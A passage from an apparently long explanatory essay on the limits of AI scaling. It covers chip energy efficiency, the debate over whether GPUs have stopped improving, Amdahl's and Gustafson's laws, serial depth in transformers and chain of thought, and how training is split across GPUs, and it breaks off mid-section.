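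Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, which constantly erase bits and lose energy in their wires, and he agreed to say so more carefully. He also pointed out that hardly anyone was working on reversible machines. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020) supports him. Frank, one of the few specialists in reversible computing, described the closest existing devices as simple oscillators and said that the transition to reversible computing might take decades even after researchers had solved the basic problems.

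With that qualification, Cannell's claim is much more defensible, but it is now about engineering, and some of the engineering is doubtful too. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* noted that 10-gigabit Ethernet sends data through 100 metres of copper with 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is 2 to 5 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit per millimetre, while Cannell's model gives about 10 even for wires with weak signals and complex error correction. An Ethernet cable is far thicker than a wire on a chip, so chips may not be able to do as well, but the example counts against a fixed energy per bit per nanometre. The cooling argument is more plainly flawed, because neither a brain nor a computer has to radiate its heat from its own surface. Blood carries heat out of the brain, and pumped fluid can carry it out of a computer. Another commenter calculated that fast-flowing water in pipes with a total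 cross-section of 0.01 square metres could remove 400 megawatts.

Even if the brain were perfectly efficient, we would learn little from that about the limits on a data centre, which can use more energy. One reply to Cannell compares birds with aeroplanes. Birds fly far on few calories, but jet fuel is cheap, so a less efficient plane can still cost less and cross the Atlantic much faster. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site uses as much power as five million brains. Cannell estimated that 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network on about a kilowatt each, a hundred times the power he estimates for a brain. He accepted that the extra power would hardly matter economically, because a human worker costs tens of thousands of times more than the energy the worker uses. Another critic said that one could always make more GPUs. Cannell answered that factories take years to expand, which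 is true, but this limits how fast the supply can grow, not its eventual size.

The dispute over speed is harder to settle. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It*, points out that transistors switch billions of times per second, while neurons fire about a hundred times per second. It argues that even if one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. Cannell disagrees, because a GPU that could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network has less than a thousandth of the memory it needs. Spreading the network over 1,000 GPUs provides the memory, but he thinks the extra computing power could then run only 1,000 copies at human speed, not one copy 1,000 times faster.

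The website and Cannell are describing different bounds. The website's figure is for the speed of one chain of dependent steps, and is meant to show what physics allows. Cannell's objection is about how much information can reach each step on existing GPUs. Hardware with memory beside its arithmetic units could reduce the gap between these bounds, although Cannell estimates that it would need much more power to run faster.

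### Whether GPUs have stopped improving

Tim Dettmers, who works on efficient AI at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that digital computers are close to their limits. He also thinks the human brain could not have grown any larger, because a pregnant woman could not digest enough food to supply two bigger brains. That limit has no direct counterpart for a computer connected to a power station, so his argument about computers depends on what he says about chips.

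Dettmers starts with the difficulty of moving data. A processor has to bring information together before it can combine it, and smaller transistors have made combining information much easier than moving it. For example, a chip's caches, the small memories that hold data for immediate use, all use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because they lie further from the arithmetic units. Dettmers says that the difficulty of moving data grows with the square of the distance. He offers no derivation, and the delay set by the speed of light grows only in proportion to distance. But his general point that data movement is the harder problem is consistent with the H100, which must do about 300 FLOP for every byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy. According to Dettmers, engineers could easily build a chip that does 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but no memory could supply it with data fast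 enough.

Dettmers next claims that steady progress in any field needs exponentially growing resources. In AI, GPUs used to provide that growth. Each generation did so much more for the same money that developers could scale up their models exponentially while their costs rose only gradually. Dettmers thinks that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018 and that later gains came from features that designers can add only once. He lists circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory stacked close to the processor, and arithmetic on 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit numbers. Going from 16 bits to 4 halved the size of the numbers twice, and two more halvings would leave a single bit. He says his research on low-precision models shows that any further change would give up either memory or speed to gain the other.

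The remaining improvements are in how GPUs work together in a rack or a data centre, and he expected these to run out in 2026 or 2027. Without better hardware at the same price, each further step in scale costs exponentially more, so in December 2025 he estimated that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

Dettmers's claim about 2018 looks too strong. The V100 was NVIDIA's leading AI chip that year, and Carlsmith puts it at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for about $10,000. An H100 does roughly ten times as many 16-bit operations per second, so at the same value for money it would cost around $100,000, but H100s have sold for much less. Part of the gain came from features on Dettmers's list, but buyers still benefit from them. His argument depends only on the weaker claim that designers have few such features left to add.

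Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied that leading training runs such as DeepSeek-V3's use only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic rate, and that systems running finished models often use less than 10% (Together AI, *Research POV*, 2025). Fu also leads the team at Together AI, an AI cloud company, that writes kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs. He added that current models are a "lagging indicator" of hardware, because developers trained them on older chips, and that clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs had hardly begun to contribute.

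Fu's numbers show that efficiency can improve, but only up to a limit. H100s reach at best about 80% of their advertised rate, so better software could make training at most four times as efficient, and a system that runs models at 5% utilisation at most 16 times. These gains can be made only once. Low utilisation also isn't always a software problem, because memory bandwidth limits any chip that serves only a few users at a time. This may explain why Dettmers calls efficient large-scale inference "largely a solved engineering problem" while Fu sees most of the hardware standing idle. The summary of The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where the two debated, describes the disagreement in similar terms, with Dettmers stressing data movement and Fu the performance that present systems leave unused.

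They also mean different things by AGI. Dettmers's definition includes physical work, most of which he thinks robots won't do economically. He has no doubt that AI is useful, and wrote in January 2026 that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text.

The more pessimistic version of Dettmers's forecast has not come true so far in 2026. NVIDIA's Rubin has 3.5 times the arithmetic throughput of Blackwell without using a narrower number format. Its memory bandwidth is about 2.4 times as high, the links within the rack are about 1.7 times as fast, and the links out of the rack are 4.5 times as fast. Arithmetic again improved faster than memory, as Dettmers would expect, but the hardware around the chip is still improving. Whether performance per dollar rose as much depends on what buyers pay for a Rubin system, which these figures do not include.

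Construction has not reached a physical limit either. In late 2026, SemiAnalysis described the American data-centre build-out for 2027 as "largely locked in" and the 2028 build-out as less secure. It named a long freeze on permits in Texas as the biggest risk. AI models also kept improving in 2026, though better training methods, and not only scaling, could explain this. Dettmers's longer deadline runs to the end of 2027, so it is too early to say he was wrong.

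### How much room is left

Dettmers's forecast concerns what developers can afford over the next few years. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, asked how far hardware could go if cost, regulation and other human constraints did not matter. Their paper, from the research group Forethought, calls itself a rough research note. It measures chip technology in FLOP per joule:

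- present chips: about 10¹³ FLOP per joule
- within the current paradigm: about 200 times better, an estimate taken from the research institute Epoch
- at Landauer's bound: about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, or three million times better

The last figure assumes 8-bit arithmetic at room temperature that erases about ten bits per FLOP. Carlsmith's figure for present multiplier designs implies about 700 erasures per FLOP, which would reduce the possible gain from three million to about 50,000. Reversible computing would raise the possible gain, perhaps by a lot.

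Cannell estimated that the GPUs of 2021 were within a factor of 100 of the nearer limit, the one for conventional machines, and probably closer to a factor of ten counting the wires. So people who say chips are near their limits and people who see room for a millionfold improvement may agree about the physics and disagree only about whether engineers will ever build something other than a conventional chip.

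If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, it gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, five times as much as present chips. At the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, it would be 500 times as efficient as the chips, and at the bottom, one-twentieth as efficient. Nobody knows, therefore, whether chips are already more energy-efficient than the brain.

Davidson and colleagues use electricity to estimate how far chip production could grow. Data centres consume 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounts for 10 to 20% of that, so AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3% of the total. They suppose that this share could grow a hundredfold, to 10 to 30%. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy the economy captures about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases give a factor of 300,000, which they round to five orders of magnitude. Collecting all of the Sun's output in space would add another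 nine orders of magnitude.

The largest factors in this calculation come from energy supply rather than from computers. The estimate assumes that society would cover much of the planet, and later surround the Sun, with solar collectors, and give up to 30% of the power to AI. It also assumes that factories could make enough chips, memory and cables to keep energy the limiting resource. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reached these limits.

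Producing more hardware also raises only the total number of operations per second. The nine further orders of magnitude would require hardware spread around the Sun, with message delays like those of Sandberg's Uranos.

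## Work that can be divided and work that must be done in order

Extra processors speed up a computation only if it has enough steps that can run at the same time. To measure this, computer scientists treat a computation as a graph. Each operation is a point, and an arrow leads from one point to another if the second operation needs the result of the first. Westrick (2025), in *The Work-Span Cost Model*, defines two quantities on this graph:

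- work *W*: the number of points, which is also the time one processor needs if every operation takes one unit of time
- serial depth *D*, which Westrick calls the span: the number of points on the longest path along the arrows

For example, adding up eight numbers takes seven additions. Adding them from left to right has a depth of seven, because each addition needs the running total from the one before. Adding them in four pairs, then adding the four results in two pairs, and then adding the last two has the same work, seven additions, but a depth of three. For a trillion numbers, adding in pairs has a depth of 40.

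*P* processors can't finish in less time than *W*/*P*, because they do at most *P* operations per unit of time. They also can't finish in less time than *D*, because the longest path has to run in order. Brent's bound, from 1974, sets a limit in the other direction:

- time on *P* processors ≤ *W*/*P* + *D*

The bound holds for any schedule that never leaves a processor idle while an operation is ready to run. The proof in *More Multithreaded algorithms* (Pollett, 2015) first counts the time steps when all *P* processors are busy. There can be at most *W*/*P* of these, because more would exceed the total work *W*. At every other step some processor is idle, so every ready operation must be running, including the next one on each of the longest remaining paths. The longest remaining path therefore gets one step shorter, which can happen at most *D* times.

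Such a schedule therefore takes at most twice as long as the best possible one, and no number of processors can speed the job up by more than *W*/*D*. This limit is 25 billion for adding a trillion numbers in pairs, and 1 for a chain in which every step needs the result of the one before. The bound assumes that results reach every processor instantly, but real machines are slower because messages take time.

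### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one processor, and 5 of those hours are steps that must run in order, while the other 95 divide perfectly. On 1,000 processors the job takes 5 + 0.095 hours, which is about 19.6 times faster. With unlimited processors it would still take 5 hours, so no machine can speed it up more than 20 times. In general, if a fraction *s* of the job is serial, *N* processors give:

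- speed-up = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

Under Amdahl's law, the share of a program that must run in order limits how much parallel hardware can speed it up. The law comes from Amdahl (1967), a defence of single processors written at IBM, which contains no equations. Gene Amdahl observed that about 40% of the instructions in real programs did data housekeeping, which seemed to be sequential. He thought a specialised machine might halve this share but was unlikely to cut it to a third, so parallel hardware could make programs at most five to seven times faster. He concluded that work on parallel speed was wasted unless sequential speed improved by nearly as much. The law also applies when the serial part is something other than arithmetic, such as a person's approval of each result.

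Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported results from Sandia National Laboratories that seemed to contradict this. Three physics programs ran between 1,016 and 1,021 times faster on 1,024 processors. Their serial fractions were 0.4% to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of about 110 to 200. According to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), major newspapers suggested that the Sandia team had disproved Amdahl's law.

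The team had in fact measured something else. Gustafson argued that people with a larger machine rarely run the same job on it. They use a finer grid or a more detailed model, and let it run for about as long as before. If the serial part stays the same size while the rest grows with the machine, and *s′* is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine, then the larger job would take one processor this many times longer:

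- scaled speed-up = *s′* + (1 − *s′*) × *N*

| Processors | Amdahl, 5% serial | Gustafson, 5% serial |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 950 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 9,500 |

The 5% means something different in each column. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* explains that Gustafson defined his serial percentage as a share of the running time on the parallel machine. If a run on 1,000 processors lasts an hour, the serial 5% takes 3 minutes. One processor would need 950 hours for the whole job, and 3 minutes is only about 0.005% of that. With this percentage, Amdahl's formula also gives a speed-up of 950, so the laws agree.

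Amdahl's law describes how soon a given job can finish, so it applies to someone who needs the answer to one question by tonight. Gustafson's law describes how large a job fits into a given time, so it applies to developers who train a bigger model because they have a bigger cluster, although the updates to the model still have to happen in order. Gustafson's law depends on the serial part staying constant, which it doesn't always do. For example, a physicist who uses a larger machine to simulate twice as many time steps, and not just a finer grid, also doubles the length of the chain of steps that must be done in order.

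### Searching for a key and squaring a number

Cryptographers have tried to build computations that extra machines can't speed up. In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (1996), Rivest, Shamir and Wagner wanted to "send information into the future" by encrypting a message so that nobody could read it until a certain time had passed. They first considered a cipher with a key short enough that one computer could try every possibility in the planned time. But each trial is independent, so *N* computers finish the search *N* times faster. The time also depends on luck, because the right key may turn up early.

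Their solution was repeated squaring. The puzzle's creator multiplies two large secret primes, *p* and *q*, to get *n*, and publishes *n*, a starting number *a* and a number of rounds *t*. The solver starts with *a* and, in each round, squares the current number and takes the remainder after dividing by *n*. After *t* rounds, the solver uses the final number to recover the key to the message.

Anyone who knows *p* and *q*, as the creator does, can take a shortcut. With *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *a* = 2 and *t* = 10, the solver computes ten remainders on division by 77: 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16. The creator divides 2¹⁰ by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16. The remainders repeat quickly here only because the primes are tiny.

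Rivest and colleagues wrote that repeated squaring "seems" intrinsically sequential and that they knew of no obvious way to parallelise it much, beyond a little parallel work within each squaring. They did not prove that solvers have no shortcut of their own. A solver could try to find *p* and *q* by factoring *n*, but with large primes this takes far longer than the squaring.

In April 1999, Ronald Rivest set a puzzle of this kind, LCS35, for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. It used a 616-digit *n* and required 79,685,186,856,218 squarings, according to The Register (2019). Rivest meant it to last 35 years. In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, he recalled that he had estimated a speed of 3,000 squarings per second in 1999 and expected computers to become about 13 times faster by 2012 and another five times faster after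 that. This would bring the speed to roughly 195,000 squarings per second by the end of the period.

Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, found the answer on 15 April 2019, about 15 years early. He used an ordinary Intel Core i7 processor and a free arithmetic library, according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*. *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) gives his computing time as three years and three months, or about 780,000 squarings per second. A second team, Cryptophage, finished on 10 May after two months, or about 15 million squarings per second. It used a new squaring algorithm on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rewire for one task.

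Both solvers did all 80 trillion squarings and saved time by making each one faster. A thousand copies of Fabrot's computer would have taken just as long as one. The puzzle limited the time less strictly than the number of steps, because the time also depended on the hardware. Rivest and colleagues had expected consumers' computers to be only a small constant factor slower than those of large intelligence agencies, but the FPGA was about 20 times as fast as Fabrot's PC. Rivest's replacement for LCS35 should take at least 15 years to solve, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019).

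### NC, P and what nobody has proved

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time to solve them grows with *n*, the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that one computer can solve in at most a fixed power of *n* steps. NC contains the problems that a parallel computer can solve in at most a fixed power of log *n* steps, using at most a fixed power of *n* processors. For an input of a million items, log *n* (in base 2) is about 20 and its square is 400, so a problem in NC may take hundreds of parallel steps, while a chain of steps done in order would take a million. Multiplying matrices is in NC, which is one reason neural networks run well on GPUs.

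Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do the work of many in turn. Most researchers think that some problems in P are not in NC, but no one has proved it. If every problem in P were in NC, then any problem that one computer can solve in reasonable time could be solved in very few sequential steps, given enough processors.

The main evidence comes from the P-complete problems. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and fast parallel programs can translate every other problem in P into it, so an NC method for just one P-complete problem would put all of P in NC. The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a diagram of logic gates given the values of its inputs. Working through the gates in order is easy, but nobody has found a general way to skip ahead. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, write that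 algorithm designers have failed to find NC methods for any of these problems. P-completeness is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that a problem has a long chain of steps that must be done in order.

### How deep a language model can compute

Nearly all large language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer processes all positions in the text at once, using information from other positions to update each one. A longer text adds parallel work to each layer, but the number of layers stays the same.

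In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the numbers inside it have at most about log *n* bits each, where *n* is the number of tokens in the input. TC⁰, which lies inside NC, is the class of problems that circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates no larger than a fixed power of *n*. Each gate can check whether at least half of its inputs are 1, even if it has a million inputs. A few levels of these gates can do the arithmetic of one transformer layer, so a fixed number of layers needs only a fixed depth.

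If TC⁰ is smaller than P, which is again likely but unproved, a transformer that answers in a single pass can't solve every case of a P-complete problem, such as the circuit value problem. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extended the result to transformers that compute with far more precise numbers than any practical model uses. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) concludes that essentially all known results place transformers that write no intermediate steps inside TC⁰.

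Merrill and Sabharwal stress that the theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, and that a transformer may easily solve short examples of a problem it can't solve in general. A model with 100 layers, for example, has room for a chain of a few dozen steps. The theorem doesn't apply to a model that reads its own output, as language models do when they write more than one token.

Written intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, add serial depth because each new token starts another pass through all the layers. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) describes the tokens as a kind of recurrent state, or memory that the model keeps updating. How much this helps depends on the number of steps. If the number grows only with log *n*, where *n* is the input length (about 20 steps for a million tokens), the model still can't solve P-complete problems, on the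 usual assumptions. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that if the number of steps can grow as a power of *n*, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that circuits of polynomial size can, including every problem in P. With no limit on the steps, it can simulate any computer program.

The 2024 paper also trained transformers on three tasks that probably need long chains of dependent steps. Shallow models succeeded when they used intermediate steps, but without them, models needed very many layers or failed completely. The theorems show only that suitable weights exist, while these experiments show that training can find them on these tasks.

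In a chain of thought, the model can use its internal results for earlier tokens when it computes later ones, but only the written token passes from the last layer back to the first. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits. In a long calculation, the model therefore has to fit its intermediate results into text, much as a person does on paper.

### The serial scaling hypothesis

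*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that progress on many important problems, including reasoning, planning and physical simulation, requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. The paper calls a problem "inherently serial" if it lies outside NC (which it defines through threshold circuits and calls TC), and it assumes that some problems in P are inherently serial.

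Part of the paper's case is theoretical. Rule 110 is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which every cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. With just eight simple rules, it can carry out any computation, so predicting the row many steps ahead seems in general to require computing every step before it. Colliding billiard balls can also imitate a computer, so the same should hold for exact predictions of many moving bodies. The paper also constructs decision problems in which finding even an approximately optimal choice is inherently serial.

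The rest of the evidence comes from other researchers' experiments. On four mathematics benchmarks, one long chain of reasoning did better than a majority vote among several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. In a task of controlling a simulated humanoid, a network with eight layers of 256 units beat one with four layers of 4,096 units.

The paper's own theorem is about diffusion models, which make an image or text by removing noise over many rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that if the network used in each round is in TC⁰, the whole process can solve only problems in TC⁰, however many rounds it runs in sequence. Extra rounds bring the output closer to a fixed target rather than extending the calculation. In practice, image quality also stops improving after about 300 rounds. The theorem does not cover networks that are badly trained or trained for another objective.

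Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their arguments concern the worst case. A parallel method may solve most examples in practice, or get close enough to the answer. For problems harder than those in P, the amount of work matters more than its order. This makes a hard Sudoku an awkward opening example for their paper, because a solver can also guess, and a thousand processors can follow a thousand guesses at once.

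Their term "inherently serial" also sounds stronger than it is. Computing a million rows of Rule 110 takes a million steps in sequence, but each of the later rows has around a million relevant cells, which a machine can update all at once. By Brent's bound, hundreds of thousands of processors would be useful. The same applies to simulating the weather or a galaxy, where each time step depends on the previous one but contains a great deal of parallel work.

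The case that mathematics must be done in order is weaker still. Liu and colleagues note that a school word problem can be written as a graph of arithmetic operations, and that evaluating such graphs is P-complete. But that result applies to graphs of unlimited size, and a school problem has only a few steps. The experiments are more persuasive. They show that a long chain of reasoning beats a majority vote among model instances, but voting is a crude way to use parallel computation because the instances don't build on each other's work. A long chain may not beat every other way of organising a team of instances.

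### Looped models

A looped, or recurrent-depth, model passes its internal results through the same layers several times before producing each token. This adds serial depth without adding weights or writing out intermediate steps. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), looped transformers can in theory do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds, and strictly more when the number of rounds grows with log *n*. They also avoid the narrow channel, because they pass a whole vector of numbers from one round to the next.

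Researchers built many such models in 2026, and *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes recurrence as a third way to scale up a language model, alongside more parameters and more tokens. *One Model to Loop Them All* (2026) reports results for Koi-4B, a model that can run one to four loops:

| Loops | Estimated score on AA-Index, a set of benchmarks | Tokens written, compared with one loop |
|---|---|---|
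| 1 | 18 | – |
| 2 | 26 | 21.8% fewer |
| 3 | 28 | 29.5% fewer |
| 4 | 29 | 32.7% fewer |

With four loops, Koi-4B scored three points higher than a model with about 6.5 times as many parameters, though most of the gain came from the second loop. It also wrote less, which suggests that the loops replaced some of the written reasoning. If the loops cover the whole model, four loops still require about 2.7 times as many sequential layer computations as one loop, even with a third fewer tokens. Because the number of loops is fixed, a single pass is still in TC⁰, whereas writing a chain of 10,000 tokens multiplies the depth by 10,000.

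Running many more loops has proved difficult. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) finds that looped models, especially the Ouro family, don't reliably improve when they run for longer. *Solve the Loop* (2026) notes that training looped models is fragile and can run out of memory at larger depths. It also cites a report that a recurrent model can use as much training computation as an ordinary model ten times its size. For now, loops supplement written reasoning rather than replace it.

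### Redesigning the computation

One objection to applying Amdahl's law to AI is that the serial part isn't fixed, because engineers can redesign a system to be more parallel. Sometimes they can do this without changing the result. When people add two long numbers by hand, they carry from one digit to the next, so the number of sequential steps grows in proportion to the length of the numbers. Chip designers found a way to work out all the carries in parallel, which gives the same sum in a number of sequential steps that grows only with the logarithm of the length.

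The usual example in AI is the move from recurrent networks to transformers. A recurrent network processes a text one token at a time and updates an internal state after each, so training it on a 10,000-token text takes at least 10,000 sequential steps. A transformer processes all 10,000 positions together, and the number of sequential steps depends only on the number of layers. This made it possible to train on far more text with the same hardware. Transformers can also use any earlier token directly, whereas a recurrent network has to store everything it has processed in a state of fixed size.

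But a recurrent network's serial depth grows with the length of the text and a transformer's doesn't, so the transformer isn't doing the same computation in a different order. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Mamba, a newer architecture that resembles a recurrent network but trains in parallel, is consistent with this, since its standard form is also in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal add that these limits could help a model learn by ruling out needlessly complicated solutions, though they have no evidence for this.

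Chain of thought recovers much of the lost depth and adds it only when a task needs it. Training on existing text stays parallel. The model works in sequence only when it writes its own reasoning, either to answer a user or during reinforcement learning.

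## Training one model in one data centre

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, requires a long sequence of weight updates, each involving a great deal of parallel work. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* compares the original transformer of 2017, which took 12 hours to train on 8 GPUs, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about two months on around 16,000. A single GPU of the kind used for Llama would have needed nearly 2,700 years to complete the same training run.

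One processor would also be too small. Training uses a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the model's error. An optimiser is the rule that turns the gradient into new weights. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, count 18 bytes of memory per parameter (that is, per weight):

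- 2 bytes for the weight that the arithmetic uses
- 4 for a more exact copy of it
- 4 for its gradient
- 8 for two running averages that the optimiser keeps

At that rate, a Rubin GPU with 288 gigabytes of memory can hold about 16 billion parameters. A model with 1.2 trillion parameters, a size that Tao and colleagues ran on 512 GPUs, needs 21.6 terabytes. That would fill the memory of 75 Rubin GPUs and leave no space for the intermediate results of the computation.

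### Four ways to split the job

Developers divide training among GPUs in four main ways.

| Form | What each GPU gets | What the GPUs exchange | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Its own share of the text | Gradients | Once per update |
| Tensor parallelism | Part of each table of weights | Partial results of multiplications | After every one or two multiplications |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | The output of one group of layers, and later its gradient | At each boundary between groups |
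| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts in each layer | Data for each token, to its experts and back | In every layer with experts |

Tensor parallelism needs the most frequent communication, so developers usually keep it inside a node, where the links are fastest. Pipeline parallelism sends much less data, because only one vector per token crosses each boundary between pipeline stages.

Expert parallelism divides the layers of a mixture-of-experts model among GPUs. Each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, which are spread across the GPUs, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. With 128 experts and 4 per token, a token uses about 3% of them. The arithmetic depends on the experts a token uses, but the memory and the gradients depend on all of them. Tao and colleagues tested this on eight GPUs by adding experts while holding the arithmetic per token steady.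 The GPUs ran out of memory at 64 experts when each held a copy of the whole model. With expert parallelism, utilisation stayed at about 42 to 44% as the model grew.

Large jobs combine these methods. Each method's traffic grows with the number of pieces it creates, while the total number of GPUs is the product of those numbers, so several moderate splits need less communication than one extreme split. Falcon-180B, for example, was trained on 4,096 GPUs with 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism.

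### The all-reduce

In data parallelism, each GPU computes a gradient from its own text. All the copies of the model must make the same update, so every GPU needs the sum of all the gradients. An operation called an all-reduce adds up numbers held by many processors and gives each of them the total.

Suppose four GPUs stand in a ring, each with a gradient cut into quarters. In the first round, each GPU sends a different quarter to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers for that quarter and passes the result on in the next round. After three rounds, each GPU has the complete sum for one quarter. Three more rounds carry the finished quarters around the ring until every GPU has all four. Each GPU has then received six quarters, or one and a half times the size of the gradient. In a ring of *D* GPUs, each receives:

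- data received = 2(*D* − 1)/*D* × size of the gradient

When GPUs sum their gradients by passing data around a ring, each GPU sends at most twice the size of the gradient, however many take part. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that GPUs can't do better if they perform the additions themselves, although network switches that add numbers on the way can roughly halve the traffic. The delay does grow with the number of GPUs, because a ring of *D* GPUs needs 2(*D* − 1) rounds. Tree-shaped arrangements need a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of *D*.

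A model of 100 billion parameters might be spread over 64 GPUs, with many such groups working on different text. Each GPU holds 6.25 gigabytes of gradients and receives about 12.5 gigabytes during the all-reduce, which takes a quarter of a second over a link that carries 50 gigabytes per second. If the developer doubles the number of groups and divides the same batch among them, each GPU has half as much arithmetic per update, but the all-reduce still takes a quarter of a second. With enough groups, the GPUs would spend most of their time waiting for gradients.

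A larger batch puts more arithmetic between successive all-reduces. In another test on eight GPUs, Tao and colleagues raised the batch from about 131,000 tokens to 4.2 million, and utilisation rose from 25% to 41%. They ran each setting only once and call the measurements preliminary.

### Idle time in pipelines

If a pipeline has eight stages and the whole batch goes through as one block, only one stage can work at a time and the other seven wait. Developers therefore cut the batch into microbatches, which follow each other through the stages. With *P* stages and *m* microbatches, the share of time that a GPU spends idle, known as the pipeline bubble, is:

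- idle share = (*P* − 1) ÷ (*P* − 1 + *m*)

With eight stages, the idle share is 88% for one microbatch, 47% for eight and 18% for 32. The share falls further if each GPU holds several separate groups of layers, so that every microbatch passes through it more than once. With four groups per GPU and 32 microbatches, the idle share is 5%, but the GPUs have to send more messages.

A newer schedule can remove all of the idle time. The backward pass computes gradients from the last layer to the first. Earlier layers don't need the gradients of a later stage's weights, so that stage can put off computing them until it would otherwise be idle. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, this takes about twice as much memory and at least 2*P* − 1 microbatches.

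Smaller microbatches can increase memory traffic, because a GPU may have to read its weights from memory again for each one. If a microbatch contains too few tokens, the arithmetic units wait for these reads instead of for the previous stage.

### The critical batch size

Larger batches would ease both problems, but they speed up training only if each update improves the model more. The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the gradient over all text. More tokens make the estimate less noisy, so the optimiser can take a larger step. Once the estimate is accurate enough, further tokens mostly repeat information already in the batch.

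The critical batch size marks the point where this happens. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, use a definition from 2018, based on how much text and how many updates a model needs to reach a given level of error:

- tokens needed = *D*min × (1 + *B*/*B*crit)
- updates needed = *S*min × (1 + *B*crit/*B*)

*B* is the batch size and *B*crit the critical batch size. *D*min is the smallest number of tokens training could need, and *S*min the smallest number of updates. At a tenth of the critical size, training needs 10% more than the minimum number of tokens, but 11 times the minimum number of updates. At the critical size, it needs twice the minimum of both. At ten times the critical size, it needs 11 times the minimum number of tokens and 10% more than the minimum number of updates. A developer who has reached the critical size can therefore at most halve the number of updates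 by enlarging the batch further, and doing so takes much more computation.

### Where utilisation falls

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined these constraints to estimate how large a training run could get. They reduced the transformer to its matrix multiplications, which make up most of its arithmetic, and wrote a program that searches for the fastest way to split a given job. The main assumptions are:

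- the run lasts three months
- the model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that a well-known 2022 study, Chinchilla, found to make best use of computation
- the batch size grows with the sixth root of the training computation, and the number of layers grows at a similar rate to the batch
- the router spreads tokens evenly among experts, and no GPU ever fails

The last assumption is optimistic, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect real runs to do worse than their model.

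Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with *N* parameters takes 120*N*² FLOP in total, so a model ten times as large needs a hundred times as much computation. To finish in the same time, it needs about a hundred times as many GPUs. But if the batch size stays the same, each update takes only ten times as much computation, so each GPU does a tenth as much work per update.

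GPUs become inefficient when each one's share of a matrix multiplication is too small. An H100 working with 8-bit numbers needs matrices with roughly 900 rows and columns to keep its arithmetic units busy. With smaller matrices, it spends more time reading and writing data than multiplying. Splitting a matrix into more pieces also increases traffic between GPUs, because they have more partial results to exchange.

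Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat the fall in utilisation as serious once it drops below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. H100s in nodes of eight reach this threshold at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which corresponds to a model of around 15 trillion parameters. The older A100 reaches it at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because NVIDIA improved the H100's arithmetic more than its links and memory.

A developer can go past this point, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggest that utilisation would typically fall in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs. Ten times as many GPUs would then do about five times as much work.

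They also simulated better hardware:

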